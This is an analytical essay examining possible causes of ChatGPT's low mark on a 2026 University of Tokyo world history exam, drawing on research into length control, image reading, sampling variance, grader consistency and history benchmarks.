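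The fault reported in ChatGPT's 2026 history essays resembles one in its 2025 mathematics answers, which explained too little. By 2026 it was writing out the reasoning that mathematics graders needed to see, but the history graders apparently still found too little reasoning in its essays.

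## What in the model or the test set-up could have caused the low mark?

No one has published a study testing any explanation against ChatGPT's actual answers. The main possible causes are overlong answers, misread pages, an unlucky attempt, a writing style better suited to chat than exams, and too little reasoning before answering. Each would affect the essays differently, and each has to be consistent with Gemini's score of 48 out of 60 on the same paper.

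### Why models lose count

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list, rather than one character at a time. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these chunks and gives the model a number for each. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) uses the example of "strawberry", which becomes "str", "raw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers instead of the letters, so it can't count the r's just by looking at the word.

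Japanese characters cause the same difficulty. The word for "industrial revolution", 産業革命, has four characters but could be one, two or four tokens, depending on the tokenizer. A rare character can take two or three tokens. *Language Matters* (2025) counts only 1,410 tokens for Japanese text in the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, compared with 4,225 for Chinese. OpenAI uses a different tokenizer, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that the number of tokens in a passage varies with the tokenizer and the kind of text.

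A model could count its tokens perfectly and still exceed a character limit, because the average number of characters per token varies. Suppose it aims for 500 tokens to meet a 600-character limit. If its tokens average 1.2 characters, the essay just fits. If they average 1.4, perhaps because the topic involves more common words, the essay is 100 characters too long.

Models don't count tokens perfectly either. Xie and Lee (2025) explain in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* that the networks behind them have no built-in running total. They gave 11 models short sentences and asked how long each was. In Chinese, average accuracy fell from 99% for one character to 45% for six and 10% for ten. The question asked for the number of "tokens", which some models may have taken literally, so these figures probably understate how well the models count characters. A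 model that reasons before answering can also write a draft and number its characters one by one.

### How far models miss a length limit

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. It combined each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words in English or characters in Chinese, and three kinds of limit ("exactly", "at most" and "at least"), which made 10,800 tests. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well the answer kept to the limit.

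When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4, though its answers still missed the target by 13% on average. Models did much better when given only a maximum length, with 19 scoring above 90 and o3-mini scoring 99.5. Those scores are the better guide to the exam, because University of Tokyo essays normally have a maximum length.

However, a model can stay within a maximum length by stopping early. A 450-character answer under a 600-character limit leaves 150 characters unused, which is nearly two sentences of the length in Kyushu's model answer. Those sentences could have explained how the events were connected. Poor length control can therefore weaken an essay's argument without causing a length deduction.

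Nearly all the models scored lower in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Japanese. They also asked models to state the length of their own answers, and one small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, repeated the length it had been asked for even when its answer was a different length. Asking a model whether it has kept to a limit is therefore a poor check.

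Reasoning models can keep to a length target considerably better than other models. Xie and Lee asked models for passages of up to 1,000 words or characters. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, missed its targets by an average of 24% in English and 19% in Chinese. The reasoning model o4-mini missed by about 4% in both. On a 600-character essay, a 19% miss is 114 characters and a 4% miss is 24. ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking is a later reasoning model from the same company, so its error is more likely to be near 4% than 19%.

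The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the model. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Across nine models, 54.9% of answers had the right length when the instruction was "Answer using exactly N words". This fell to 36.7% when the number came at the end of a longer sentence, and to 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". One change in wording moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first to fifth place among 11 models. These answers were far shorter than an exam essay, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was tested with reasoning turned off, so the percentages don't carry over to ChatGPT's essays. But the results show that two models can respond very differently to the same prompt.

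Line limits are another complication because a model has no answer sheet to fill. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists character counts as an effective way to control length, and paragraph counts without a word count as an ineffective one. "Within 20 lines" could be similarly vague unless the prompt gives the number of characters per line. In its own test, Toshin avoided this problem by converting each line to 30 characters. LifePrompt may have done the same.

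### An overlong essay under two marking rules

In a hypothetical case, an essay with a 600-character limit is worth 20 points, and the answer's content deserves 16. A lenient grader takes off one point for each 5%, or part of 5%, over the limit. A strict grader gives zero to any essay over the limit. The other answers on the paper earn 15 of the remaining 40 points.

| Essay length | Essay mark, lenient rule | Whole paper, lenient rule | Essay mark, strict rule | Whole paper, strict rule |
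|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 characters | 16 | 31 of 60 | 16 | 31 of 60 |
| 624 characters (4% over) | 15 | 30 of 60 | 0 | 15 of 60 |
| 714 characters (19% over) | 12 | 27 of 60 | 0 | 15 of 60 |

In the example, the other answers get 15 points so that the strict rule reproduces ChatGPT's actual mark. Under that rule, an overrun of 24 characters, less than one line of the answer sheet, would halve the score for the whole paper.

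If the essays got a low mark only because they were too long, a grader who ignored their length would give them a much higher mark. The reported comment about weak logical connections suggests that they had other faults, because a grader who rejected a good essay for its length would have no reason to criticize its logic.

ChatGPT's other marks also make a strict length rule less likely. If world history counted towards its humanities total, ChatGPT earned about 142 of 180 points (79%) on the Japanese paper and the second history or geography paper combined. Those papers normally limit the length of answers too. A rule that gave zero for small overruns would probably have greatly lowered those marks too, unless Kawaijuku's instructors used different rules for different subjects. Length deductions may still explain a few of the lost points.

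### Misreading the scanned page

LifePrompt gave the models scanned pages, so ChatGPT had to read the questions from images. A model that reads images divides each page into small patches and works out the text from their patterns. Japanese is harder to read this way than English because many characters have a dozen or more strokes and differ only slightly from one another. The character for the Song dynasty, 宋, looks much like 宗, which means a religious sect. Context usually shows which character is meant, since a question about medieval Chinese trade is unlikely to contain "sect" where a dynasty belongs.

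Context helps less with numbers and instructions. "From the 16th century" and "from the 18th century" are both plausible in a question about trade, and misreading one as the other would make the whole essay cover the wrong period. The model could also overlook one of the designated terms, the character limit or the second half of a two-part question. It could misread map labels that run in several directions, or attach small-type notes to the wrong passage in a source extract.

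Models still make mistakes on images that people find easy to read. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 short questions about images, in categories that range from reading text to tracking objects. The questions were checked to confirm that people could answer them, so the errors are more likely to come from perception than from unclear questions.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 82.1% without tools on CharXiv, a test with questions about charts in scientific papers, up from 67.0% for the previous version. The score rose to 88.7% when the model could run its own Python code. OpenAI recommends turning Python on for visual tasks of this kind, but it is unclear from the coverage whether LifePrompt did. None of the image tests in OpenAI's announcement measures how well the model reads a page of dense Japanese.

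ChatGPT's marks in other subjects suggest that it read most of the exam correctly. It got full marks in mathematics and over 90% in physics and chemistry, where the questions contain diagrams and one misread symbol can ruin an answer. It also scored reasonably well, as estimated from its totals, on the Japanese paper, which has long passages in vertical columns. Misreading could explain most of the marks lost in world history only if a page was unusually hard to read or ChatGPT made one crucial mistake in reading it.

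If the model misread the question, its essay would leave out a required term, cover the wrong century or fail to answer part of the question. Those errors would fit the comment about weak connections less well than the talk-show remark about failing to understand what the questions required.

Toshin's typed version of the exam is the closest thing to a test of this explanation. Toshin reported that GPT-5.2 scored at least 80% on the second-stage exam for humanities applicants, or 352 of 440 points. In LifePrompt's test, ChatGPT scored about 345, excluding the Common Test. Typing the questions may therefore have made little difference overall, though the two schools' instructors could have marked differently. Toshin didn't publish its world history mark, which could still have been low. A model that lost 45 points in world history could still reach 352 if it lost no more than 43 elsewhere.

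### One attempt out of many possible ones

A model chooses each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different essays. Early choices affect everything that follows. If the opening sentence presents British expansion as a series of wars, the rest of the essay will probably be about wars and may leave out the profits of trade. Another attempt could begin with trade and get the whole argument right.

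*User-Grounded Fidelity Probes* shows how misleading one attempt can be. Higashida asked models to write programs that simulate addition on a Japanese abacus, and scored each program from 0 to 7 by how far it got through a series of sums. On a single attempt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 7, which looked like a clear difference in ability. He then collected five attempts from each model.

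| Model | Scores in five attempts, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7, 2, 7, 7, 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7, 7, 3, 7, 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3, 7, 7, 7, 7 |

Each model failed once and succeeded four times. If three models each have a one-in-five chance of failing, there is a 38% chance that exactly one fails when each makes a single attempt. Someone who saw only those attempts could easily conclude that the one that failed was worse than the others.

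Essays probably vary less than these programs, because one weak sentence usually loses a point or two, while one wrong line can make a program's output useless. A world history paper also has several questions, and good luck on some should partly cancel out bad luck on others.

The size of the loss makes pure chance even less likely. Suppose ChatGPT would normally match Gemini's 48 points on the paper, and that the long essay was worth 20. At Gemini's rate of 80%, the essay would normally earn 16 points. Even if ChatGPT's essay earned nothing, its total would fall only to 32. To score 15, ChatGPT would have to lose another 17 points on the other questions.

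If LifePrompt submitted the whole paper in one prompt, bad luck could have affected several answers at once, because ChatGPT might have started in a terse style and kept to it throughout. Bad luck on this scale would be much less likely if each question had a separate prompt. The coverage doesn't say which method LifePrompt used.

### A style that suits chat better than exams

After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. People or other models choose between two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The model's default style therefore depends on which kinds of answer the judges chose.

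A person who asks a chatbot about the British Empire may prefer a quick overview with headings and short points. The layout shows which facts belong together, and the reader can ask a follow-up question if a reason is missing. An exam essay is one block of prose, and the grader cannot ask questions. If a model compresses its usual outline into 600 characters, it loses the headings, which were the only sign of how the points were related.

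Such an essay would read much like the earlier passage listing facts about Britain's wars and colonies, which is accurate but gives few reasons. Hedging would have a similar effect, because a phrase such as "various factors contributed" avoids error but takes up space without earning marks.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "more structured" in everyday use and said the Thinking version had "clearer structure and more useful detail". These descriptions are consistent with an outline-like style, but a structured answer can also be well argued. Xie and Lee mention that researchers have had to correct for a bias towards long answers in an automated comparison of chatbots. If judgements with a similar bias shaped ChatGPT's training, they could have encouraged overlong answers. No published study appears to show that preference training makes history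 essays more compressed, list-like or hedged.

A model that concentrates on length from the first word may write a worse answer than one that plans the content and then shortens it. Xie and Lee made models count down as they wrote, with a number before every word. On one set of tasks, this raised the share of GPT-4.1's answers with exactly the right length from 9.7% to 74.9%, but lowered the average quality score from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model wrote a free draft first and then rewrote it with the countdown, 66.9% of its answers had exactly the right length and the average quality score rose to 5.33.

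The graders reportedly found many correct facts but few stated reasons in ChatGPT's essays, which is consistent with style being the main cause. If it was, an instruction to explain why each event led to the next should alone raise the mark considerably.

### Whether ChatGPT reasoned enough

ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers, and its results in mathematics show how much this can help. *GPT‑5.2 による科学と数学の前進* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that better scores on hard mathematics reflect stronger general reasoning rather than a narrow skill. It says the improvement should carry over to coding, data analysis and the design of experiments, a list that does not include essays.

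There is good reason to expect training to improve a model's history essays less, perhaps much less, than its mathematics. A developer can give a model thousands of mathematics problems, check the final answers automatically and reward the reasoning that led to correct ones. A history essay has no single correct answer, so a person or another model has to decide the reward, and either may overlook a missing cause if the prose reads well. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-5.2's training to show whether it produced this difference.

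In Toshin's test, the models also spent less time on history than on any other subject. They answered the Japanese and world history questions in one to two minutes, while mathematics took up to 20. Models write far faster than people, but two minutes still leaves little time to compare several plans, count characters and revise. Toshin's times cover Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-5.2, so speed alone doesn't explain why ChatGPT did worse than Gemini.

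A question's wording can also keep a model from showing reasoning it is capable of. Higashida asked Claude Opus 4.7 about Plimpton 322, a Babylonian clay tablet with a table of numbers. When he asked whether it was a trigonometric table, the model spent about 50 seconds on its answer and didn't derive the formula behind the numbers. When he explicitly asked for the derivation, it spent about 340 seconds and worked it out in full. He concluded that the wording of the first question had limited the answer. Similarly, when an exam question asks candidates to "describe" a process, a trained candidate knows to include causes, but a model may take the instruction literally and leave them out.

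The reasoning setting could also have affected the mark. OpenAI ran most of its published tests of GPT-5.2 at the highest reasoning effort available to developers, and it warned that ChatGPT might give slightly different results. LifePrompt's setting is unknown. A higher setting would probably improve control of length, because the model could count and revise its drafts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for exact lengths rose from 55.4 to 61.3 with reasoning, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 48.4 to 44.0.

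### What Gemini's mark rules out

Gemini earned 33 more points than ChatGPT on the same questions. Hard questions, poor scans or strict grading cannot explain this gap if they affected both models equally. Each proposed cause therefore requires a reason why it would lower ChatGPT's score more, which a fairly simple experiment could test.

| Possible cause | Why ChatGPT might have suffered more | Experiment |
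|---|---|---|
| Overlong answers | The wording of the limit worked better for Gemini. | Mark the same essays again without length deductions. |
| Misread pages | Gemini reads scanned Japanese more accurately. | Type in the questions and keep everything else the same. |
| Bad luck | ChatGPT's attempt was unusually poor, or Gemini's unusually good. | Collect at least five complete papers from each model. |
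| Chat style | Google and OpenAI trained their models towards different styles. | Ask ChatGPT to state the reason for each development. |
| Too little reasoning | ChatGPT spent less effort on history, or used it less well. | Repeat the test at several effort settings. |

Earlier results make length a weak explanation for the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of keeping to an exact length, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0. For lengths between 256 and 2,048 words or characters, a range that includes a 600-character essay, o3-mini stayed above 70 while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell as low as 37. Google may have overtaken OpenAI by the time of the exam, since length control responds well to training. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to count the words in their own answers, which raised their scores on length tests by about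 21 points on average. But no published results show that Gemini 3 Pro controlled length better than GPT-5.2.

Style explains the gap more easily, because it differs between companies and could lower essay marks without affecting mathematics. It also matches the graders' only reported comment on the world history answers. Style is the most likely main cause, though this judgement is based on how well it fits the marks, not on a direct test.

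Style alone could account for most of the lost points. Essays that included every relevant fact but didn't connect them would earn 20% under the stricter of the two invented marking schemes for the Kyushu essay. With full marks on the ten points of factual questions, the whole paper would score 20, and a few missing facts or a modest length deduction would lower that to 15. Under the more generous scheme, the paper would score 30, so other causes would have to account for a further loss of 15 points.

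## How far can the mark be trusted?

ChatGPT's world history answers were almost certainly weak, but other graders could easily have given them five or ten points more. The score of 15 out of 60 comes from one set of answers, one marking scheme and an unknown number of graders, and no other organisation's mark for GPT-5.2 on this paper is known. The closest checks are Toshin's test of the whole exam and research on how consistently people mark history essays.

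### Toshin's test of the same exam

On 25 and 26 February 2026, Toshin gave the University of Tokyo's second-stage exam to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released that month, and to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. It tested them as soon as the candidates had finished, to get results before questions and answers spread online.

Toshin typed in the questions and gave every length limit in characters. Its teaching department wrote sample answers, allocated the points and set the marking criteria on the day of the exam. The marks included partial credit. It is unclear who marked the AI models' answers.

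All three models scored at least 80% in both the humanities and science tracks. Claude came first with nearly 90%, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.2. The order was the same in science, which has no history paper, so GPT-5.2's third place isn't evidence of a problem with history. All three got full marks in mathematics for humanities applicants, but they had trouble with diagrams. On one question that asked for a drawing, Claude worked out the equations but couldn't draw the figure.

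Toshin's parent company, Nagase, sells AI-based practice courses and an AI system for marking essays. Like LifePrompt, it benefits when AI does well on a famous exam.

Toshin's criticism of the history answers was about Japanese history, where the University of Tokyo gives candidates historical sources and asks about the period. Candidates must restate what they read in the historical terms the examiners want, but the models tended to just summarise it. For example, if a source describes a landowner turning away a provincial official, a good answer doesn't just repeat the incident but identifies the estate's right to exclude officials and explains what that meant for the provincial government.

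This resembles the "weak logical connections" in ChatGPT's world history answers, since both involve a missing explanation. But the models were given the material in Japanese history, while ChatGPT probably had to recall much of it in world history. Toshin also didn't attribute the fault to GPT-5.2 in particular.

Toshin discussed the models' shortcomings in its announcement but reported no weakness in world history. This is slight evidence that GPT-5.2 did better in Toshin's test, because a mark of 25% would have been an obvious thing to mention. The evidence is only slight because the comments mostly describe the three models together, so one model's poor result could have gone unmentioned.

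### Whether Toshin's total leaves room for a mark of 15

GPT-5.2 scored only 15 points in world history, so it needed 337 of the other 380 points, or 89%, to reach 80% of the second-stage total (352 points). It scored all 80 points in mathematics, so it needed 257 of the remaining 300, or 86%, across Japanese, English and the second history or geography paper.

In LifePrompt's test, ChatGPT earned about 250 of those 300 points, if world history counted towards its total. Seven more points would have brought its overall score to 80%, even with 15 in world history.

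The table shows the lowest world history mark that would still give a total of 352, depending on how well GPT-5.2 did on everything else.

| Score rate on the other 380 points | Points earned | Lowest possible world history mark |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 304 | 48 |
| 85% | 323 | 29 |
| 87% (ChatGPT's approximate rate in LifePrompt's test) | 330 | 22 |
| 89% | 338 | 14 |
| 95% | 361 | 0 |

A mark of 15 is harder to believe if GPT-5.2's total was well above 80%. At 85%, or 374 points, it would have needed 279 of the 300 points (93%) in Japanese, English and the second history or geography paper. ChatGPT scored about 83% on the same papers in LifePrompt's test. Toshin's announcement puts GPT-5.2's total between 80% and Claude's score of nearly 90%, but its text gives no exact figure.

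All this assumes that Toshin counted world history. Toshin reported how long the models took on world history and Japanese history, so it must have given them both, but it didn't say which two papers it counted in the humanities total. The total is therefore consistent with LifePrompt's result but doesn't confirm it. A world history mark of 50 would also fit if the model scored 79% on everything else.

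### Differences between the two tests

Toshin's and Kawaijuku's tests differed in several ways that could change an essay or its mark, so even if Toshin had published a much higher world history mark, it wouldn't prove that Kawaijuku's instructors had marked badly.

| | Toshin | LifePrompt | Possible effect on the essay mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, setting unknown | GPT-5.2 Thinking, effort level unknown | Large if Toshin used a mode with less reasoning |
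| Questions | Typed text, with images for figures and tables | Scanned pages | Usually small, but large if the model misread an instruction |
| Length limits | Always in characters | Unknown | Large if the scheme had a severe length penalty |
| Prompt | Unpublished | Unpublished | Large if only one prompt asked for reasons or exam style |
| Date | Day of the exam | Unknown | None without web access |
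| Marking scheme | Toshin's own | Unpublished | Large |
| Graders | Unknown | Kawaijuku's instructors | Several points |

The marking scheme probably matters most. Under the two invented schemes for the Kyushu essay, the same list of correct but unconnected facts earned 40% with one and 20% with the other. The prompt and the length limits come next, because they affect what the model writes. A later test date could have helped ChatGPT if it had web access, since preparatory schools publish model answers soon after the exam, but a later date couldn't explain a low mark.

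### How closely history graders agree

The best evidence on graders comes from England, where the exam regulator, Ofqual, has measured how much examiners disagree. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues recruited teams of up to eight examiners for each of 23 exam papers from 2016 and 2017. A team usually had a chief examiner, two team leaders and five ordinary examiners. The examiners first practised on sample answers, and the chief examiner discussed the marking standard with them where necessary. Everyone on the team then marked the same 100 anonymous scripts.

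The researchers subtracted the chief examiner's mark from each of the other examiners' marks. The average difference shows whether the team marked more generously or more harshly than its chief. The standard deviation shows how widely the differences varied, with about two-thirds normally falling within one standard deviation of the average. The table converts both figures to points on a 60-point paper. Students usually take AS exams at 17 and GCSEs at 16.

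| Paper and exam board | Average difference | Standard deviation | Average difference, out of 60 | Standard deviation, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS history, AQA | +2.2% | 14.8% | +1.3 | 8.9 |
| AS history, OCR | +11.2% | 10.2% | +6.7 | 6.1 |
| AS history, Pearson | +2.1% | 12.7% | +1.2 | 7.6 |
| GCSE mathematics, three boards | −0.5% to +0.2% | 1.8% to 2.0% | −0.3 to +0.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

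The marks in history spread five to eight times as widely as those in mathematics. Another grader would therefore probably leave ChatGPT's full marks in mathematics almost unchanged, but could change its world history mark a good deal.

At the widest spread, 8.9 points, a second grader would have about a one-in-six chance of giving ChatGPT's answers 24 or more. The average successful applicant's mark was roughly 36, and the chance of a second grader giving ChatGPT at least that would be below 1%. These estimates assume that the differences between graders follow a bell curve and that the first grader was neither harsh nor generous on average.

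A whole team can also be too harsh or too generous, as the OCR paper shows. If Kawaijuku's instructors were 6.7 points harsher than other graders, the chance of a second mark of 36 or more would rise to about 5%. This estimate uses both the largest average difference in the table and the widest spread, so it is a fairly extreme case.

The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is even harder to explain by chance. Suppose both papers deserved the same mark, and each grader's error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points. The difference between the two marks would then have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and a gap of 33 points or more would occur less than 1% of the time. Such a gap would be more likely if one model had a harsh grader and the other a generous one.

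These figures may overstate the disagreement among graders who share a Japanese marking scheme. English history examiners generally place an essay in a broad band of quality, which leaves more to judgement than awarding points for listed facts and links. But the examiners in each English team all used the same scheme, so the figures don't cover disagreement between schools with different ones. Holmes and colleagues also excluded examiners whose marking the chief examiner considered seriously flawed.

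Marks may also vary more when less is at stake. In data from live exams, the spread for AS history was 11.2%, compared with 14.8% in the study. The researchers suggested that their scripts were harder to mark than those used for monitoring, and that examiners may have thought less carefully when no student's result depended on them. No student's result depended on Kawaijuku's marks either, though a national newspaper was going to report them.

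Using several graders would help more than finding one very experienced one. Across all subjects, team leaders differed from the chief examiner by 6.6% of the marks on average, only slightly less than the 7.4% for ordinary examiners. When the researchers compared each mark with the team's middle mark instead of the chief examiner's, the spread on the AQA history paper fell from 14.8% to 10.2%.

Large disagreements between examiners are much rarer than small ones. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used 16.4 million marks from England's live marking in summer 2017. Nearly all came from answers that senior examiners had already marked and placed among other examiners' work as a check. The paper used the differences between the marks to calculate how likely students were to receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would produce. The probability ranged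 from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving either that grade or an adjacent one was above 95% in every qualification.

*1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* puts the probability for history at about 56%, a figure Sherwood read from Ofqual's chart. Sherwood, a consultant who campaigns for changes to grading, calls the other 44% of grades wrong. Rhead and colleagues point out that an essay can deserve more than one mark, so a different grade isn't necessarily a mistake. A mark of 20 could be just as defensible as ChatGPT's 15, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a mark near Gemini's 48.

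Graders disagree less on short answers. In the international studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, graders of six-point questions gave the same mark 46% to 75% of the time and came within one point of each other 87% to 98% of the time. If the University of Tokyo's exam followed its usual format, the long essay would be the main source of uncertainty, and each short essay would add a point or two.

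### Whether graders mark machine-written text differently

Recent studies of how people judge text they believe a machine wrote have had mixed results. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged whether human or AI writing reproduced a literary style more faithfully. They preferred the AI text 47.8% of the time when the researchers labeled the texts correctly and 61.5% when they swapped the labels. The texts were the same, so the labels alone changed about one choice in seven.

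*Know Your Author* (2026) found no such effect in ratings of short stories. Stories with a human label averaged 4.72, those with an AI label 4.52 and those with no label 4.37, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to leave out an unwelcome result. The study might still have missed a small penalty for the AI label.

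University admissions are closer to an exam. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions officers gave much lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. The researchers' automated scoring system also rated those essays lower, though not as low as the officers did. So part of the penalty is probably due to worse writing, and the rest may come from suspicion of AI.

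That suspicion might not affect the marking of a history exam that an AI takes openly. An admissions essay should describe the applicant in the applicant's own words, so using AI can seem dishonest. Kawaijuku's instructors, however, were marking answers for a test of AI, so they had no reason to punish ChatGPT for cheating.

The graders' expectations could still affect how they read an ambiguous sentence. Some Japanese verb forms leave it unclear whether one event caused the next. A grader who expects a machine to list facts may read such a sentence as only a sequence of events, but credit a student who wrote it with an explanation. Under the more generous of the invented schemes, an essay denied credit for three implied links would lose 9 of its 30 points. A grader could also be biased in the model's favor, if its fluent prose and reputation for reasoning made a vague link seem clear.

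The same school gave Gemini 48 points, so a general bias against machines cannot explain why ChatGPT scored lower. For bias to explain the gap, the graders would have needed to know which model wrote which answers and to mark ChatGPT more harshly. There is some evidence of such a bias in AI reviewers of research papers, though not in human graders. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the reviewers' ratings did not change significantly when papers disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, but they fell when an AI was named as the author. When asked only for a rating, the reviewer model Flash significantly marked down papers attributed to an AI agent named ChatGPT, and Haiku marked down those attributed to agents named ChatGPT or Gemini.

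### What is unknown about Kawaijuku's marking

Kawaijuku's instructors probably knew that they were marking AI answers. The Asia Business Daily reported a comparison that some of them made with the 2025 mathematics answers. Those instructors must have known which company's model they were discussing, but LifePrompt could have told them after they finished marking. The world history graders may have had different information.

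It is also unknown whether the same person marked ChatGPT's and Gemini's world history papers, or how Kawaijuku settled any disagreement between graders. England's exam boards have two examiners mark some long answers independently. If the two marks are close enough, the student receives the higher one, and otherwise the senior examiner's mark.

Kawaijuku's marking scheme can't be compared with the university's because neither is public. Kawaijuku has long prepared students for this exam, so its instructors should know roughly what earns marks. They could still be consistently harsher or more generous than the university's graders.

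This uncertainty also affects the headline comparison with human applicants, because the university marked their written answers and Kawaijuku marked ChatGPT's. ChatGPT finished 18 points ahead of the best admitted humanities applicant. That lead is about 4% of the 440 second-stage points, so slightly more generous marking by Kawaijuku could account for it.

LifePrompt could answer most of these questions fairly cheaply. It could remove the models' names from the world history answers, mix them with typed copies of students' essays, and ask two instructors to mark the whole set independently. If it also published the answers and the marking scheme, teachers elsewhere could judge whether 15 points was fair.

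## How well do models do on other tests of historical reasoning and essay writing?

A historian has to recall facts, interpret sources and build an argued answer, and a model can be good at one of these and poor at another. A historian of British trade and empire, for example, might have to recall the date of the first Navigation Act, work out why a London merchant wrote a pamphlet praising the Acts and how far to believe it, and explain how the profits of trade led to wars with France.

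Most tests measure more than one ability, so their scores are easy to misread. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, distinguishes giving a model source documents from asking it to recall facts from its training. A poor recall score therefore doesn't show that a model reads documents badly.

### The program that sat the essay paper in 2016

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) started a project called "Can a Robot Get into the University of Tokyo?" The "robot" was a collection of programs that universities and companies built for different subjects. The programs took mock exams every year from 2013, and NII reported the best team's mark in each subject under a single nickname.

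NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016) gives the marks for mock versions of the University of Tokyo's world history exam, set by the preparatory schools Sundai in 2015 and Yoyogi Seminar in 2016. The entry from NII, Yokohama National University and Nagoya University scored 16 out of 60 on the 2016 exam.

| Part of the paper | 2015: program | 2015: student average | 2016: program | 2016: student average |
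|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long essay | 9 of 26 | 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 4.6 |
| Short essays | 4 of 24 | 6.5 | 4 of 20 | 3.5 |
| One-word answers | 8 of 10 | 6.4 | 9 of 20 | 6.4 |
| **Total** | **21 of 60** | **17.2** | **16 of 60** | **14.5** |

NII's announcement doesn't explain how the program wrote its essays. Essay systems of that period typically copied sentences from textbooks and glossaries. These systems usually started by identifying the question's theme, period, length limit and designated terms. They then searched for matching sentences, chose a set that covered the terms within the limit, put the sentences in order and trimmed them to fit.

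A program of this kind selects sentences without planning an argument. If it copies a textbook sentence about how the Navigation Acts damaged Dutch trade, the essay includes that causal link. But the essay will connect the profits of trade to the wars with France only if a textbook also has a sentence making that connection.

Even so, the 2015 program earned more than twice the student average on the long essay. Under Sundai's scheme, copied facts and any links copied with them earned about a third of the marks. If ChatGPT's essays really earned as little as 10%, Kawaijuku probably used a much harsher scheme or ChatGPT lost marks for something else, such as length.

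The program's 16 points and ChatGPT's 15 aren't on the same scale, because they come from different questions, set ten years apart and marked by different schools. More than half of the program's points came from one-word answers, while the split of ChatGPT's points is unknown. NII also chose its best team's result, and the teams had built their programs for this exam.

Human help could also make a difference. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) notes that researchers in the NII project sometimes modified or annotated questions before giving them to the programs. NII disclosed such help in mathematics and physics in 2016 but mentioned none in world history.

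NII's standard scores imply that the students' 2016 marks had a standard deviation of about 8 points, so only a handful of the 620 who took world history would have reached 36, the rough estimate for a successful applicant on the real exam. Students may improve greatly before February, preparatory schools may mark mocks more harshly than the university marks the real exam, or the estimate may be too high. If Kawaijuku marked the models as it would a mock, 15 could be close to an ordinary candidate's mark, and Gemini's 48 would be extraordinary.

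The project reportedly ended in 2016, partly because its researchers could not build a machine that grasped meaning broadly enough.

### Recalling facts

Multiple-choice questions come closest to testing recall alone. In 2016 a separate program by the company Nihon Unisys scored 77 out of 100 on a mock world history paper for the Common Test's predecessor, where students averaged 44.8. *A Feature-based Classification Technique for Answering Multi-choice World History Questions* (2015) explains that such question-answering systems usually classify the question by type, search for relevant text and extract an answer, none of which requires planning an essay.

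Harder questions exposed gaps in what early chatbots knew. Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, tested seven models on questions from Seshat, a database about past societies. Each of the 36,577 questions is about whether a society had a certain characteristic in a certain period, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*. The possible answers are present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. For example, a model might have to say whether a kingdom had a written legal code, and whether the evidence is direct or historians have inferred the answer.

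The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 46%, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, had 33.6%. Guessing would give 25%. Balanced accuracy averages a model's success rate on each of the four answers, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. By simple accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo scored 53%, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B.

Models did better on earlier periods, and the more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, told the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, that the models were great for basic facts but not yet up to PhD-level questions. The team hoped to test newer models such as o3. Stanford's copy of the results still lists only the original seven models, so the 46% score applies only to models from 2024.

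By the time of LifePrompt's test, models had little trouble recalling facts for questions closer to school level. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, lists Gemini 3 Pro first among 14 models on the world history questions in JMMMU-Pro, a Japanese-language test, with a score of 96.7%. ChatGPT's Common Test results also support this.

### Interpreting sources

HistBench, released in 2025, tests models on difficult historical material. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* describes its 414 questions, which range from finding facts in primary sources to interpreting manuscripts and images, and involve 29 ancient and modern languages. Even with online search, GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly, Grok 3 17.6% and DeepSeek-R1 15.0%.

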